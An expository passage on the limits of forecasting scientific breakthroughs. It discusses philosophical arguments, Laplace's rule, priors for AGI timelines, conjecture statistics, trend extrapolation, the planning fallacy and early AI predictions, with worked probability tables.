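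MacIntyre argues in the book that predicting a radically new concept requires "the present elaboration of the very concept" (quoted in Virmajoki, 2023, *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*). This is one of four reasons he gives for thinking human affairs unpredictable. According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, the others include people's inability to predict some of their own future actions.

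Scientists have sometimes described a discovery in detail before anyone made it, when it didn't require radically new concepts. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to describe an unknown metal with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about six times that of water. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, which fits the description closely. Mendeleev could do this because he already had the concepts of an element, an atomic weight and a density. He had no comparable way to predict when someone would find the metal.

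An inventor can also describe an invention before anyone can build it. Leo Szilard's patent application described a nuclear chain reaction eight years before the first reactor ran. The wheel example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because anyone who understands a wheel can soon carve one.

Virmajoki, a philosopher at the University of Turku, also discusses a version of the argument about evidence. Suppose a theory implies a fact that nobody yet believes. People who doubt the fact have reason to doubt the theory too, so they cannot use the theory to predict confidently that someone will discover the fact. The discovery makes the theory credible, but by then it is too late to predict the discovery. This is a good reason not to be certain, but people can still think a discovery likely. Many chemists doubted Mendeleev's table before 1875, and one of them could reasonably have given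 the metal Mendeleev predicted a one-in-three chance of existing.

### Questions that nobody can ask yet

In *The problem of future knowledge*, the American philosopher Rescher (2012) extends the argument from answers to questions, concluding that we cannot foresee even which questions future scientists will ask. The ancients knew swords well, but could not have asked how much carbon a blade contained or how well it conducted electricity, because they lacked those concepts.

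This explains why lists of expected breakthroughs leave out some of the most important ones. It is less of a problem for forecasts about cancer, fusion or the Riemann hypothesis, since people have long been asking about them. But answering an old question may require a new one. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it by way of a conjecture about elliptic curves that grew out of questions Yutaka Taniyama posed in 1955. A mathematician in 1700 could have understood Fermat's claim without any idea that this other problem existed.

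Research with a different aim can also lead to a discovery. Rescher's example is Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some birds a weakened culture. They fell ill and recovered, and later survived a dose strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken. Pasteur then investigated why, which led to new vaccines. Someone trying to predict when those vaccines would arrive would have had little reason to watch that experiment.

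Even so, Rescher grants that people can in principle predict that scientists will make a particular discovery, but he thinks nobody can foresee its nature.

### Describing a solution by what it does

MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker can't predict the invention of the wheel by explaining how a wheel works, because the explanation already invents it. He could have predicted instead that within ten years someone would find a way for two people to move a stone that now takes ten people. His listener could have understood this and checked it ten years later without either of them inventing anything. People who forecast when a breakthrough will arrive usually describe it in the same way, by its effects. A cure for cancer is whatever makes patients well and keeps them well, and a fusion power station is one that sells electricity from fusion.

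A mathematical conjecture shows most clearly the difference between predicting what a discovery will consist of and predicting that it will occur. The Riemann hypothesis has had an exact statement since 1859, so mathematicians knew exactly what a proof had to establish before they knew how to prove it. When Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof, the statement was already in Mathlib, a shared Lean library of mathematics. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that he therefore could not have worded it to suit his proof. Two independent programs compared his theorem's statement with the library's, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report that the statements matched exactly.

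Recognising a solution does not require understanding it either. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Two days after the release, KIberblick wrote that nobody had yet understood the proof. Mathematicians therefore knew that the problem was solved but still couldn't explain the solution, so they couldn't have described it a year earlier.

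They could also predict what the answer would be. On the page for Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 63 forecasters gave a 92 percent chance that the hypothesis would be found true if someone settled it by 2100. They had good reason, since computers had checked more than ten trillion of the points it concerns and found no exception.

The forecast dates had much less support. In November 2025, one group on Metaculus had a median of 2044 for a proof, while another group of 21 people there had a median of December 2059, according to the page for isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*. Both groups knew exactly what they were forecasting, but their medians were more than fifteen years apart, and the proof came within a year.

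A forecast can therefore be meaningful and still have no basis. An alchemist in 1600 who predicted that someone would make gold from another metal by 1700 knew what gold was, and a goldsmith could have tested the result. But making gold requires changing the nucleus of an atom, and nobody discovered the nucleus until 1911. Around 1980, a team in Berkeley used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold. The alchemist's goal was achievable, but nothing known in 1600 could have supported a particular date.

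### A date without the answer

People can sometimes calculate when an answer will be found without knowing anything about the answer itself. In the 1990s many banks protected messages with a cipher that had about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, built a machine that could test some 90 billion keys a second. Anyone who divided the number of keys by that speed knew that the machine would find the right key within about nine days if it kept running, even though nobody could name the key in advance without breaking the cipher. In a public contest that July, the machine found it after 56 hours.

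This example shows that someone can sometimes know when a solution will come without knowing what it is. The engineers could set a deadline because their list of candidates had to include the right one, they had a quick test for each candidate, and they knew how fast they could run the tests.

Medical researchers rarely have all of these. When the National Cancer Institute tested large numbers of chemicals in the 1960s, it had a test and could count how many chemicals it tested each year, but nobody could promise that the list contained a cure. Rescher makes a similar point by comparing science with mining. Geologists can estimate how much oil or gold remains to be discovered because they know the size of the earth and can compare the part they have explored with the rest. Nobody knows how much science has yet to discover, so the same calculation is impossible.

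Being less precise makes a forecast safer, but it may not make up for this. Rescher illustrates the trade-off between precision and certainty with a tree that looks about 25 feet high. We can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and virtually certain that it is between 15 and 35. Dates seem to work the same way, since "between 2030 and 2100" is safer than "in 2045". But we can judge how wide to make the range for the tree because we can see it, whereas for an unknown solution even a range of seventy years may be too narrow.

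### How many obstacles are left?

The lack of a complete list leads to a more serious objection to predicted dates, which is that nobody can know how many more obstacles remain without knowing the solution. Rescher borrows Immanuel Kant's principle that every answer raises new questions, and in a research programme some of those questions are new obstacles. Physicists could find the stray neutrons from reactor-made plutonium only after they had made the plutonium, and the heat losses of hotter fusion plasmas only after they had heated the plasma.

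A simple model shows how much this affects a date. Suppose a goal has two known obstacles, each of which takes five years to remove, and researchers work on one at a time. Each time they remove one, they find another behind it with probability p. Each known obstacle then leads to an average of 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) obstacles, counting itself, so the expected total is 2/(1 − p).

| Chance of finding another obstacle (p) | Expected number of obstacles | Expected wait | Chance that there are only the two known ones |
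|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 years | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 20 years | 25% |
| 80% | 10 | 50 years | 4% |
| 90% | 20 | 100 years | 1% |
| 100% | No limit | Never | 0% |

All five forecasters would agree about everything they could see and disagree only about p. Raising p from 80 to 90 percent doubles the expected wait, but someone who has watched researchers remove three or four obstacles cannot tell those two values apart. A plan that lists only the known obstacles implicitly sets p to zero, so its date is the earliest in the table.

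The model is too pessimistic in assuming that researchers must remove every obstacle they find. They may find a way round several at once, or learn that they already have the tool they need. In 1900 David Hilbert wrote that proving numbers such as 2 to the power √2 transcendental must lead to "entirely new methods" (quoted by Cosgrave in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*). Hilbert knew as much mathematics as anyone alive, but he overestimated how much was missing. Around 1920 he predicted that nobody in his audience would live to see the proof for 2 to the power √2. Alexander Gelfond's method of 1929 built on a way of expanding functions that George Pólya had used in a 1916 theorem, so its starting point had already been in print for about four years when Hilbert made his prediction. In 1934 Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently solved the general problem within about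 two months of each other.

Not knowing how many obstacles remain is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, but it does not by itself show that a breakthrough is far away. It most weakens forecasts that set a narrow range by adding up the time for each known step.

### When the question is wrong

A problem may also rest on a false assumption, as the search for a single cancer cure did, since cancer proved to be hundreds of diseases. In the 1880s physicists were trying to measure how fast the earth moves through the ether, an invisible substance thought to carry light. Instruments were improving quickly, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected a good measurement by 1900. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built a sensitive enough instrument in 1887 and found no sign of the motion. In 1905 Albert Einstein published a theory that did not require an ether, and physicists gradually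 stopped trying to measure the earth's speed through it.

Rescher explains that nobody can rule this out beforehand because scientists learn from science itself what is possible and which questions make sense. They would need some of the future results to know whether today's question is a good one. People can also mistake a good question for a senseless one. He notes that "splitting the atom" once sounded like a contradiction in terms, because atoms were by definition indivisible.

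Even an exact mathematical question can contain a false assumption. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. A forecast that mathematicians would settle the problem within a century would therefore have been right only if it counted a proof of impossibility. The Riemann hypothesis was safer to forecast because the Metaculus question allowed for a disproof. Questions about a cure or a power station usually count only success, so forecasters have to leave some probability that it will never happen.

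### What can be estimated

Virmajoki accepts that we may be unable to predict the results of future science, but thinks philosophers have concluded too much from this. Their argument assumes that future discoveries will require radical changes in our concepts, and he points out that this too is an assumption about the future. Some goals may need no such change. George Low's group, for example, was right in 1961 that a moon landing required no breakthrough. But the assumption is hardest to check before a problem is understood. Researchers who don't know the cause of a disease can't tell whether the explanation will fit their present concepts or need new ones.

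He also argues that we can know useful things about future research without knowing its results. In his example, governments cannot predict whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but they pay for expensive experiments because they have good reason to expect that the experiments will help answer that question.

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up, particle physicists had calculated that their theory would break down at the energies the collider could reach unless a new particle, such as the Higgs boson, or some other new effect appeared. They could therefore expect to learn something important whether or not the Higgs existed, and in 2012 they announced that they had found it. A proposed larger machine, the Future Circular Collider, has no similar guarantee, and Virmajoki mentions a dispute about it. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks it costs too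 much for its chance of making discoveries, while the philosopher Michela Massimi defends it based on a different view of scientific progress.

Predicting when a test will give an answer is an exception to the claim that the future of science is unknowable, but it doesn't tell us when a test will succeed. A company testing an Alzheimer's drug can often predict to within about a year when it will have results, but not whether the drug will work. If the drug fails, there is one fewer candidate, and the date of a cure is as uncertain as before.

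Virmajoki mainly proposes mapping several possible futures instead of trying to predict particular discoveries. One of his scenarios follows the historian Thomas Kuhn, who held that long periods of steady research within an accepted framework alternate with revolutions that replace it. A funding agency that takes this scenario seriously might fund some rival lines of research in case the main one fails. Virmajoki is responding to the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who held that we cannot use present knowledge to judge the promise of a project that may overturn that knowledge, as Galileo's did.

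Scenarios are useful for this kind of planning, but they can't help someone judge whether to expect a cure by 2040, because Virmajoki deliberately leaves out how likely each one is. A scenario with a cure in 2040 and another with none by 2100 can both be reasonable, and a patient would need probabilities to know how seriously to take the first.

### What the argument rules out

The philosophers have shown that nobody can give the details of a discovery that depends on a radically new concept until someone has that concept. A single undiscovered step can therefore make a whole schedule unreliable, because planners can't estimate how long it will take to reach an idea nobody has had when they don't know what work it requires.

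The same limit applies to people who say that a breakthrough is at least fifty years away, because they too would need to know how much work remains. In a remark that Rescher quotes, the physicist Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate, judged it "highly improbable" that atoms held any appreciable amount of energy that people could tap. He was responding to speculation about atomic bombs in a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy. (Rescher dates the book to 1950, but it came out in 1920.) Millikan gave no date, but confidently ruling out a breakthrough takes at least as much knowledge as confidently predicting when it will arrive.

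The argument does not rule out giving a probability that someone will reach a clearly described goal by a certain year, but the forecaster needs evidence that does not depend on knowing the solution, such as how long similar problems have taken. In a footnote, Rescher quotes an anonymous writer in *Scientific American* in 1920 who compared the scientist to a sailor crossing an uncharted sea and the forecaster to a scribe left on the dock. The writer said that if the scribe knew what lay on the other side, the scientist would not have to make the voyage. That is true, but a scribe with records of earlier voyages can still say how many of the ships came back within a year.

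## Can a probability be given without knowing the solution?

Someone with no idea how to cure cancer can still count the years researchers have tried without success. Several statistical methods can turn such a count, a measured trend, or a list of steps into a probability that a breakthrough will come by a given year. The arithmetic is easy, but the answers depend heavily on the forecaster's assumptions.

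### The same chance every year

The simplest model uses a hazard rate, the chance that a breakthrough comes in the next year given that it has not come yet. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance of a breakthrough within m years is 1 − (1 − h)^m. At 1 percent a year, the chance is 9.6 percent within ten years and 39.5 percent within fifty, and it reaches 50 percent after 69 years.

The expected wait in this model never gets shorter. A forecaster who puts the hazard rate at 1 percent a year will give a median wait of 69 years today, and the same 69 years in 2050 if nothing has happened by then. Fusion is jokingly said to be always thirty years away, and a forecaster who believed its hazard rate was constant at about 2.3 percent a year could consistently repeat that estimate for decades without making a mistake.

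A model with a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of a breakthrough each year until one happens, can give a range of dates, though a very wide one, if there is good evidence for the rate. It also requires that researchers learn nothing from failed years that brings success closer, and that the amount of effort stays the same. Radioactive atoms decay at a constant rate, but research programmes usually don't behave so simply, and nobody knows the hazard rate for most unsolved problems.

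### Laplace's rule and the cure for cancer

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance of success when the rate is unknown. He first treated every possible value of the yearly chance, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely, then updated this assumption using the record of successes and failures. After n years without success, his rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) of success in the next year.

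To look further ahead, a forecaster multiplies the chances of failure in each coming year:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1)

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving (n+1)/(n+m+1) as the chance of no success within m years. The chance of success in that time is then m/(n+m+1), which reaches one half when m is n + 1. A problem that has been open for fifty years has a median wait of 51 more years, almost exactly the pattern Peter Turchi remembered from fusion research.

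The National Cancer Institute was founded in 1937. Counting from that year gives these chances for the three best-known promises about cancer:

| Promise | Years without success (n) | Years allowed (m) | Chance by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, for 1976 | 34 | 5 | 5/40 = 12.5% |
| 2003, for 2015 | 66 | 12 | 12/79 = 15% |
| 2026, for 2036 | 89 | 10 | 10/100 = 10% |

A member of Congress in 1971 could have worked out the figure in the first row without knowing anything about viruses or genes, and it would have been a much better guide than the advertisement in the *New York Times*. But the missed dates don't show that the rule is accurate. In 1971 it also implied a 56 percent chance of a cure by 2015, so over the longer period it slightly favored an outcome that didn't happen.

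The answer also depends on when the count starts. Nothing about tumours changed in 1937, and other years are just as easy to defend.

| Count starts | Reason | Chance of a cure by 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 400 BC | Greek doctors describe cancer | 0.4% | About 4450 |
| 1896 | Doctors first treat cancer with X-rays | 7% | 2157 |
| 1937 | National Cancer Institute | 10% | 2116 |
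| 1971 | National Cancer Act | 15% | 2082 |
| 2001 | Approval of imatinib | 28% | 2052 |

The essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count when the chance of the event rose significantly, and averaging over several start years if no single one stands out. That rules out starting with the Greeks, who had no way to cure cancer that had spread. The estimates from the four modern start years average 15 percent, but someone who chose other years could easily get 10 or 20.

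### Why the rule starts too high

When there is no record, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. The same essay applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, and gets a 50 percent chance of collapse within a year. For cancer, the rule implies that in 1937 the new institute had a 91 percent chance of finding a cure within ten years. Nobody who had worked on a hard problem would have believed that, and the overestimate shrinks only slowly as failed years accumulate.

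The choice of time unit can matter too. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. A seismologist who treats the decade as a single trial gets a two-thirds chance that the next decade will also be quiet, while one who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 52 percent. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy by treating time as continuous, so the chance of an event within t years, after T years without one, is t/(T + t). For a cancer cure by 2036, this gives 10/99 instead of 10/100, because the unit hardly matters after nearly a century without a cure. They warn that their formula is still too optimistic when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

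A better remedy is to replace the 50 percent chance that Laplace's rule assigns to the first year. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) starts with a first-year chance of 1/N and chooses N by looking at comparable projects. In the simplest version of his method, after n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule.

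In 2020, Davidson estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost, and counted from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Laplace's rule gives 20 percent. If the chance in the first year is instead set at 1 in 100, the probability falls to 9 percent. It falls to 4 percent with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, and to 1.5 percent with 1 in 1,000.

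The same formula makes a cure for cancer by 2036 look less likely. Someone who thought in 1937 that a cure had a 1 in 100 chance of coming in the first year should now give a cure by 2036 a 5 percent chance, half of what Laplace's rule gives. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 would make it 2.5 percent.

A long run of failures is fairly weak evidence for anyone who already expected the problem to be hard. Eighty-nine years of failure lower a yearly chance of 1 in 100 only to 1 in 189. Davidson draws the same conclusion about AGI, arguing that a sceptic who put the chance by 2036 well below 5 percent could not rely mainly on the failures since 1956, and must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds of years.

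The difficulty now is choosing N. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, in a median of 75 years, and tried to adjust for the failed fields missing from the list. He also checked that his numbers would not be absurd for other technologies. If scientists are trying to build ten world-changing technologies and a forecaster gives each a high chance, several should arrive every decade, far more than history suggests. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for AGI, but called all his arguments for it fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

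Laplace's rule also implies that success will come eventually, since m/(n+m+1) approaches 1 as m grows. Davidson's central estimate included a 10 percent chance that nobody can ever build AGI.

These methods do not support a particular date. The median of 2116 for cancer is a by-product of starting the count in 1937. But the methods do limit how confident someone can be without further evidence. A person who is 90 percent sure of a cure by 2036, or 99.9 percent sure that there will be none, needs evidence beyond the record of failure.

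### Counting effort instead of years

A year of cancer research in 1937 involved far fewer people than a year does now, so counting each as one trial seems wrong. The obvious correction is to count researcher-years, where one person working for a year is one trial. But this can change the answer a lot. If a field will do as much work in the next ten years as in its whole history, Laplace's rule gives it an even chance of success in that time. Davidson found that counting researcher-years raised the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 20 to 71 percent.

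That correction assumes the millionth researcher-year contributes as much as the first, which is doubtful because easier ideas tend to be found first. Davidson pointed to evidence that fields have needed ever more researchers to keep progress steady. He therefore counted each 1 percent increase in the total work done so far as one trial, so a field growing at a steady percentage rate has the same number of trials each year, and more if its growth speeds up.

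Davidson took 4.3 percent a year as the normal growth of research, based on American figures for 1930 to 2014, but the number of AI papers had been growing by 11.4 percent a year. Accounting for this faster growth doubled his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036, from 4 to 8 percent. He also tried counting each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system. This gave 15 percent, partly because he allowed for a later start to the count. He combined all the versions to reach 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

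A forecaster who bases a date on the amount of effort must also predict that effort. Davidson assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in a cautious case and $100 billion in an aggressive one. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which passed the cautious figure 13 years early. The planners of the 1976 fusion programme made the opposite mistake, since their dates depended on funding they never received.

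Counting effort also shows how much Dario Amodei's promise about cancer depends on the claim that AI could fit a century of progress into ten years. If it can, the years to 2036 count as 100 ordinary years, and Laplace's rule gives a 53 percent chance (100/190) of a cure by then, instead of 10 percent. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the probability is 35 percent instead of 5. Someone who accepts the speed-up can therefore reasonably think a cure by 2036 about as likely as not, but without it there is little reason to go above 10 percent. The calculation assumes that all the work is equally easy to speed up, but waiting to see whether patients survive is harder to speed up than other work.

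### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has better records than most fields, because people usually know when a conjecture appeared and when someone settled it. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) used Wikipedia's list of conjectures and found dates for 144, of which 60 were settled and 84 still open. In the simplest model that fitted the data, an open conjecture has the same chance of being settled every year, about 1 percent.

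They had little confidence in the result. The number of new conjectures had been growing by about 2 percent a year, so many on the list were too recent to have been open for long. The list also seemed to be missing conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve, probably because a problem has to stay unsolved for a while before it becomes famous. With so few cases, several other curves fitted about equally well.

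In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports a similar exercise by the research group AI Impacts, which found a half-life of 117 years, meaning half of the conjectures were still open after that time. That is a hazard rate of about 0.6 percent a year, while the 1 percent rate implies a half-life of 69 years. Both exercises used Wikipedia, so the gap comes largely from choices about the data and the fitting. Bergal also warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it.

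Hisano and Sornette reluctantly forecast a 41 percent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. This looks like a mistake. At 1 percent a year, 41 percent is the chance of settling the problem within 53 years of 1971, when it was first stated precisely. But it was still open in 2012, and the chance of settling it in the remaining 12 years was only about 11 percent. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, which would raise the figure somewhat, but hardly to 41 percent.

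The conjecture data also raise the question of whether a problem's age matters. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* compares the constant rate with a rule very close to Laplace's, under which something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting between t/3 and 3t more years. Applied in 2019 and counting from a letter Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956, the rule gave P versus NP an even chance of being resolved between 2040 and 2208. The two approaches disagree about old problems. A conjecture that has been open for 300 years has an 86 percent chance of staying open for another 50 under the age-based rule, but a 61 percent chance if the rate is a constant 1 percent a year.

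The disagreement disappears if some conjectures are much harder than others. Mathematicians solve the easy ones early, so those still open after 300 years are mostly hard. The average chance of an open conjecture being solved in a given year therefore falls with age, even if the chance for each conjecture stays constant. This favours the age-based rule when only a problem's age is known.

The age-based rule works only if the forecaster comes across the problem at a random point in its life. Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the comparison, heard about P versus NP within months of its 1971 statement. If he had applied the rule then, he would have expected a solution within months, but the problem is still open 55 years later. Forecasts of breakthroughs often fail to meet this condition, because people tend to ask for a date when a problem is new or when something exciting has just happened.

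The rates changed in 2026. Six of the seven Millennium problems were open at the end of 2025. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of being solved in 2026, the chance of two or more being solved was about 1 in 700, yet two were solved, both with AI. Laplace's rule also did badly. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years, so the rule gave it a 0.6 percent chance of being solved in 2026, while forecasters on Metaculus, who also knew about recent progress in AI, had implied 5 or 6 percent.

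A reader of Lipton's post had anticipated the problem, arguing that such statistics ignore the tools mathematicians have. The reader argued that the chance of a solution jumps when a new tool arrives, then falls as people exhaust it. A forecaster can estimate a rough range from conjecture data while the tools stay the same, but can't tell from the data when they are about to change.

### Extending a trend

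Trend extrapolation uses more information than a count of failures because it follows a measure that improves before the goal is reached. *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's survey from Oxford, brings together a decade of work on statistical models of performance curves, which track measures such as a technology's cost.

In a common model, the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random fluctuation. If the fluctuations have a typical size s and there are T years of data, the typical error of a forecast t years ahead is s × √(t + t²/T). The t term comes from future fluctuations, and the t²/T term comes from not knowing the true average rate of change. The second term is larger when the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back.

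Suppose a machine would be useful if it cost a quarter of what it costs now, and for twenty years its cost has fallen by about 10 percent a year, give or take 10 percentage points. Extending the trend gives a date 14 years away. The formula gives a 16 percent chance that the cost will be low enough after 10 years, and an 83 percent chance after 20. So even with a steady trend and a known target, the forecast is a range about ten years wide, with a one-in-three chance that the actual date falls outside it.

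The harder requirement is a reason to think that some level of the measure is enough. Davidson looked for one in biology. Using a colleague's estimate of the brain's computing power, he estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. He took another colleague's figure of 10⁴¹ for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Either figure might indicate how much computing it takes to develop AGI, but they differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If the largest computation grew tenfold every two years, it would reach the second level 34 years after the first, and even a perfect forecast of computing would not reduce that gap.

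Fusion researchers knew what level they needed, but their trend stopped when governments put off building the next machine. For cancer, nobody has found a suitable measure. Trend extrapolation therefore supports a range of dates only if people understand a problem well enough to name the level that would solve it. Otherwise, it can predict when the measure will reach a given level, but not when the breakthrough will come. Computing forecasts had the best record in the checks of old predictions, and they were mostly about things that faster and cheaper machines would clearly make possible.

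### Multiplying the chances of each step

A forecaster can also list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, and is in use on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

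| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
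| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that their result was much lower than their intuition suggested, and conceded that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

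Small errors compound in such a product. Ten steps at 80 percent each give 11 percent, and ten at 90 percent give 35 percent. Few people can tell an 80 percent chance from a 90 percent one, yet the difference triples the answer. The timing of one step also affects the chances of others. If the algorithms came in 2028, there would be 15 years left to build robots and chip factories, and a war in 2040 would be too late to matter. People can easily forget this when they estimate each step, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they took the earlier steps into account and in some cases changed their numbers a lot.

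The usual objection is that multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps ignores alternative routes. If the goal can be reached without a step, that step shouldn't be on the list. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept the steps general enough to cover any kind of algorithm and assumed only that the AI would run on ordinary semiconductor chips. This is a fair answer for most of the steps. Robots are included because of the contest's strict definition, and someone who cares only about AI that does office work or research could drop that step.

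It would also take many alternative routes to reach a high probability. If there were a second, independent way past each of the three hardest steps, with the same odds as the first, the 40 percent would become 64, the 16 would become 29, and the 46 would become 71. The total would rise from 0.4 to 1.8 percent, more than four times as high but still far below what the judges believed. Most of the disagreement must be about the individual numbers, above all the 16 percent for cost.

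A list can also leave out obstacles, which makes the product too high. When nobody understands the problem, a forecaster can't tell whether the missing routes or the missing obstacles matter more. The method works best as a limit on confidence. Anyone who is 90 percent sure of a breakthrough that requires ten separate steps has to believe that each step is about 99 percent likely on average.

### The planning fallacy

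People tend to underestimate how long their plans will take, even when they know that similar plans ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish a thesis in 34 days on average, but took 56. Even their estimates for the case in which everything went as badly as it could averaged only 49 days.

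Kahneman had made this mistake himself. In the 1970s he was part of a team writing a school textbook in Israel, and its members guessed they would need about two more years. He then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert said about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, although a few minutes earlier his own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took another eight years.

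The usual remedy is reference class forecasting. The planner finds similar projects, both finished and abandoned, works out the distribution of their durations or costs, and starts from that distribution instead of from the plan. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the method for practical use, and the British government adopted a version for transport schemes in 2004. Enough railways and bridges have been built for planners to work out how much money to add to a budget to be 80 percent sure of staying within it.

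The reference class for a breakthrough is small, and its members differ widely. Forecasters can still use it to correct a schedule and give a range of dates for work that people mostly understand, such as building the next large fusion machine. For a cure whose mechanism is unknown, the most useful number is often the share of similar efforts that never succeeded. That number is also the hardest to find, because nobody keeps a list of abandoned goals.

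The planning fallacy also doesn't justify moving every forecast later. Buehler and his colleagues found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. Most of the vaccine specialists whose 2020 forecasts were too late were predicting other people's work, as were the forecasters who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Adding ten years would have made their forecasts less accurate.

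### Predicting from networks of concepts

A newer method is to look for signs of a coming discovery in the scientific literature. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) treat research as a network of concepts, such as "quantum algorithm" or "computer architecture". Two concepts are linked in a given year if enough papers deal with both. Using papers on quantum computing from 1990 to 2023, they trained a model to predict which pairs would be linked one to five years later, and how strongly.

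The model uses 59 features of the network. One of the most important, the Adamic–Adar index, counts the neighbours that two concepts share, giving more weight to those with few links. Two topics linked to the same obscure technique are more likely to become linked to each other than two that share only a very common one.

The predictions were accurate by the usual measure. Given one pair that was later linked and one that was not, the model ranked the linked pair higher about 95 times in 100, even five years ahead. For robotics, advanced materials and brain implants, Maillart and colleagues trained the model on earlier years and tested it only on links from 2022 and 2023, and the results were about the same. Predictions of a link's strength were typically off by 57 percent after one year and 82 percent after five.

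These scores make the method look better at predicting discoveries than it is. At five years, the most useful feature was whether the two concepts were already linked, so much of the accuracy comes from predicting that existing combinations will continue. A new link is also far more common than a breakthrough. Maillart and colleagues say that they forecast precursors and have not yet tested whether the links they predict lead to unusually important papers.

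The model also works only with concepts that already have names. It could have detected that papers were starting to connect two known fields, but it could not include a concept that nobody had published. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict discoveries of that kind. A new link between "immune system" and "pancreatic cancer" also would not show whether a treatment was three years away or thirty. A funding agency could use the predictions as a list of places to look over the next five years, but they don't give a date or a probability for a cure.

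## How have forecasts of advanced AI fared?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would identify them correctly at most 70 percent of the time after five minutes. He thought they would need a memory of about a billion binary digits. Home computers had roughly that much in 2000, but no program could yet hold such a conversation. The AI model GPT-4 met Turing's standard in 2024, about 24 years later than he predicted. In a study by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took it for a human 54 percent of the time after five minutes.

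### Simon, Minsky and a more cautious poll

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American pioneers of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and one would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky later denied saying it.

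Simon and Newell had real results to build on. In 1956 their program Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a famous logic textbook. But the program searched through possible chains of reasoning, and the number of chains grows so fast with their length that the same method could not reach hard theorems. It also did not show how a machine might do other things that intelligence requires, such as recognising a chair.

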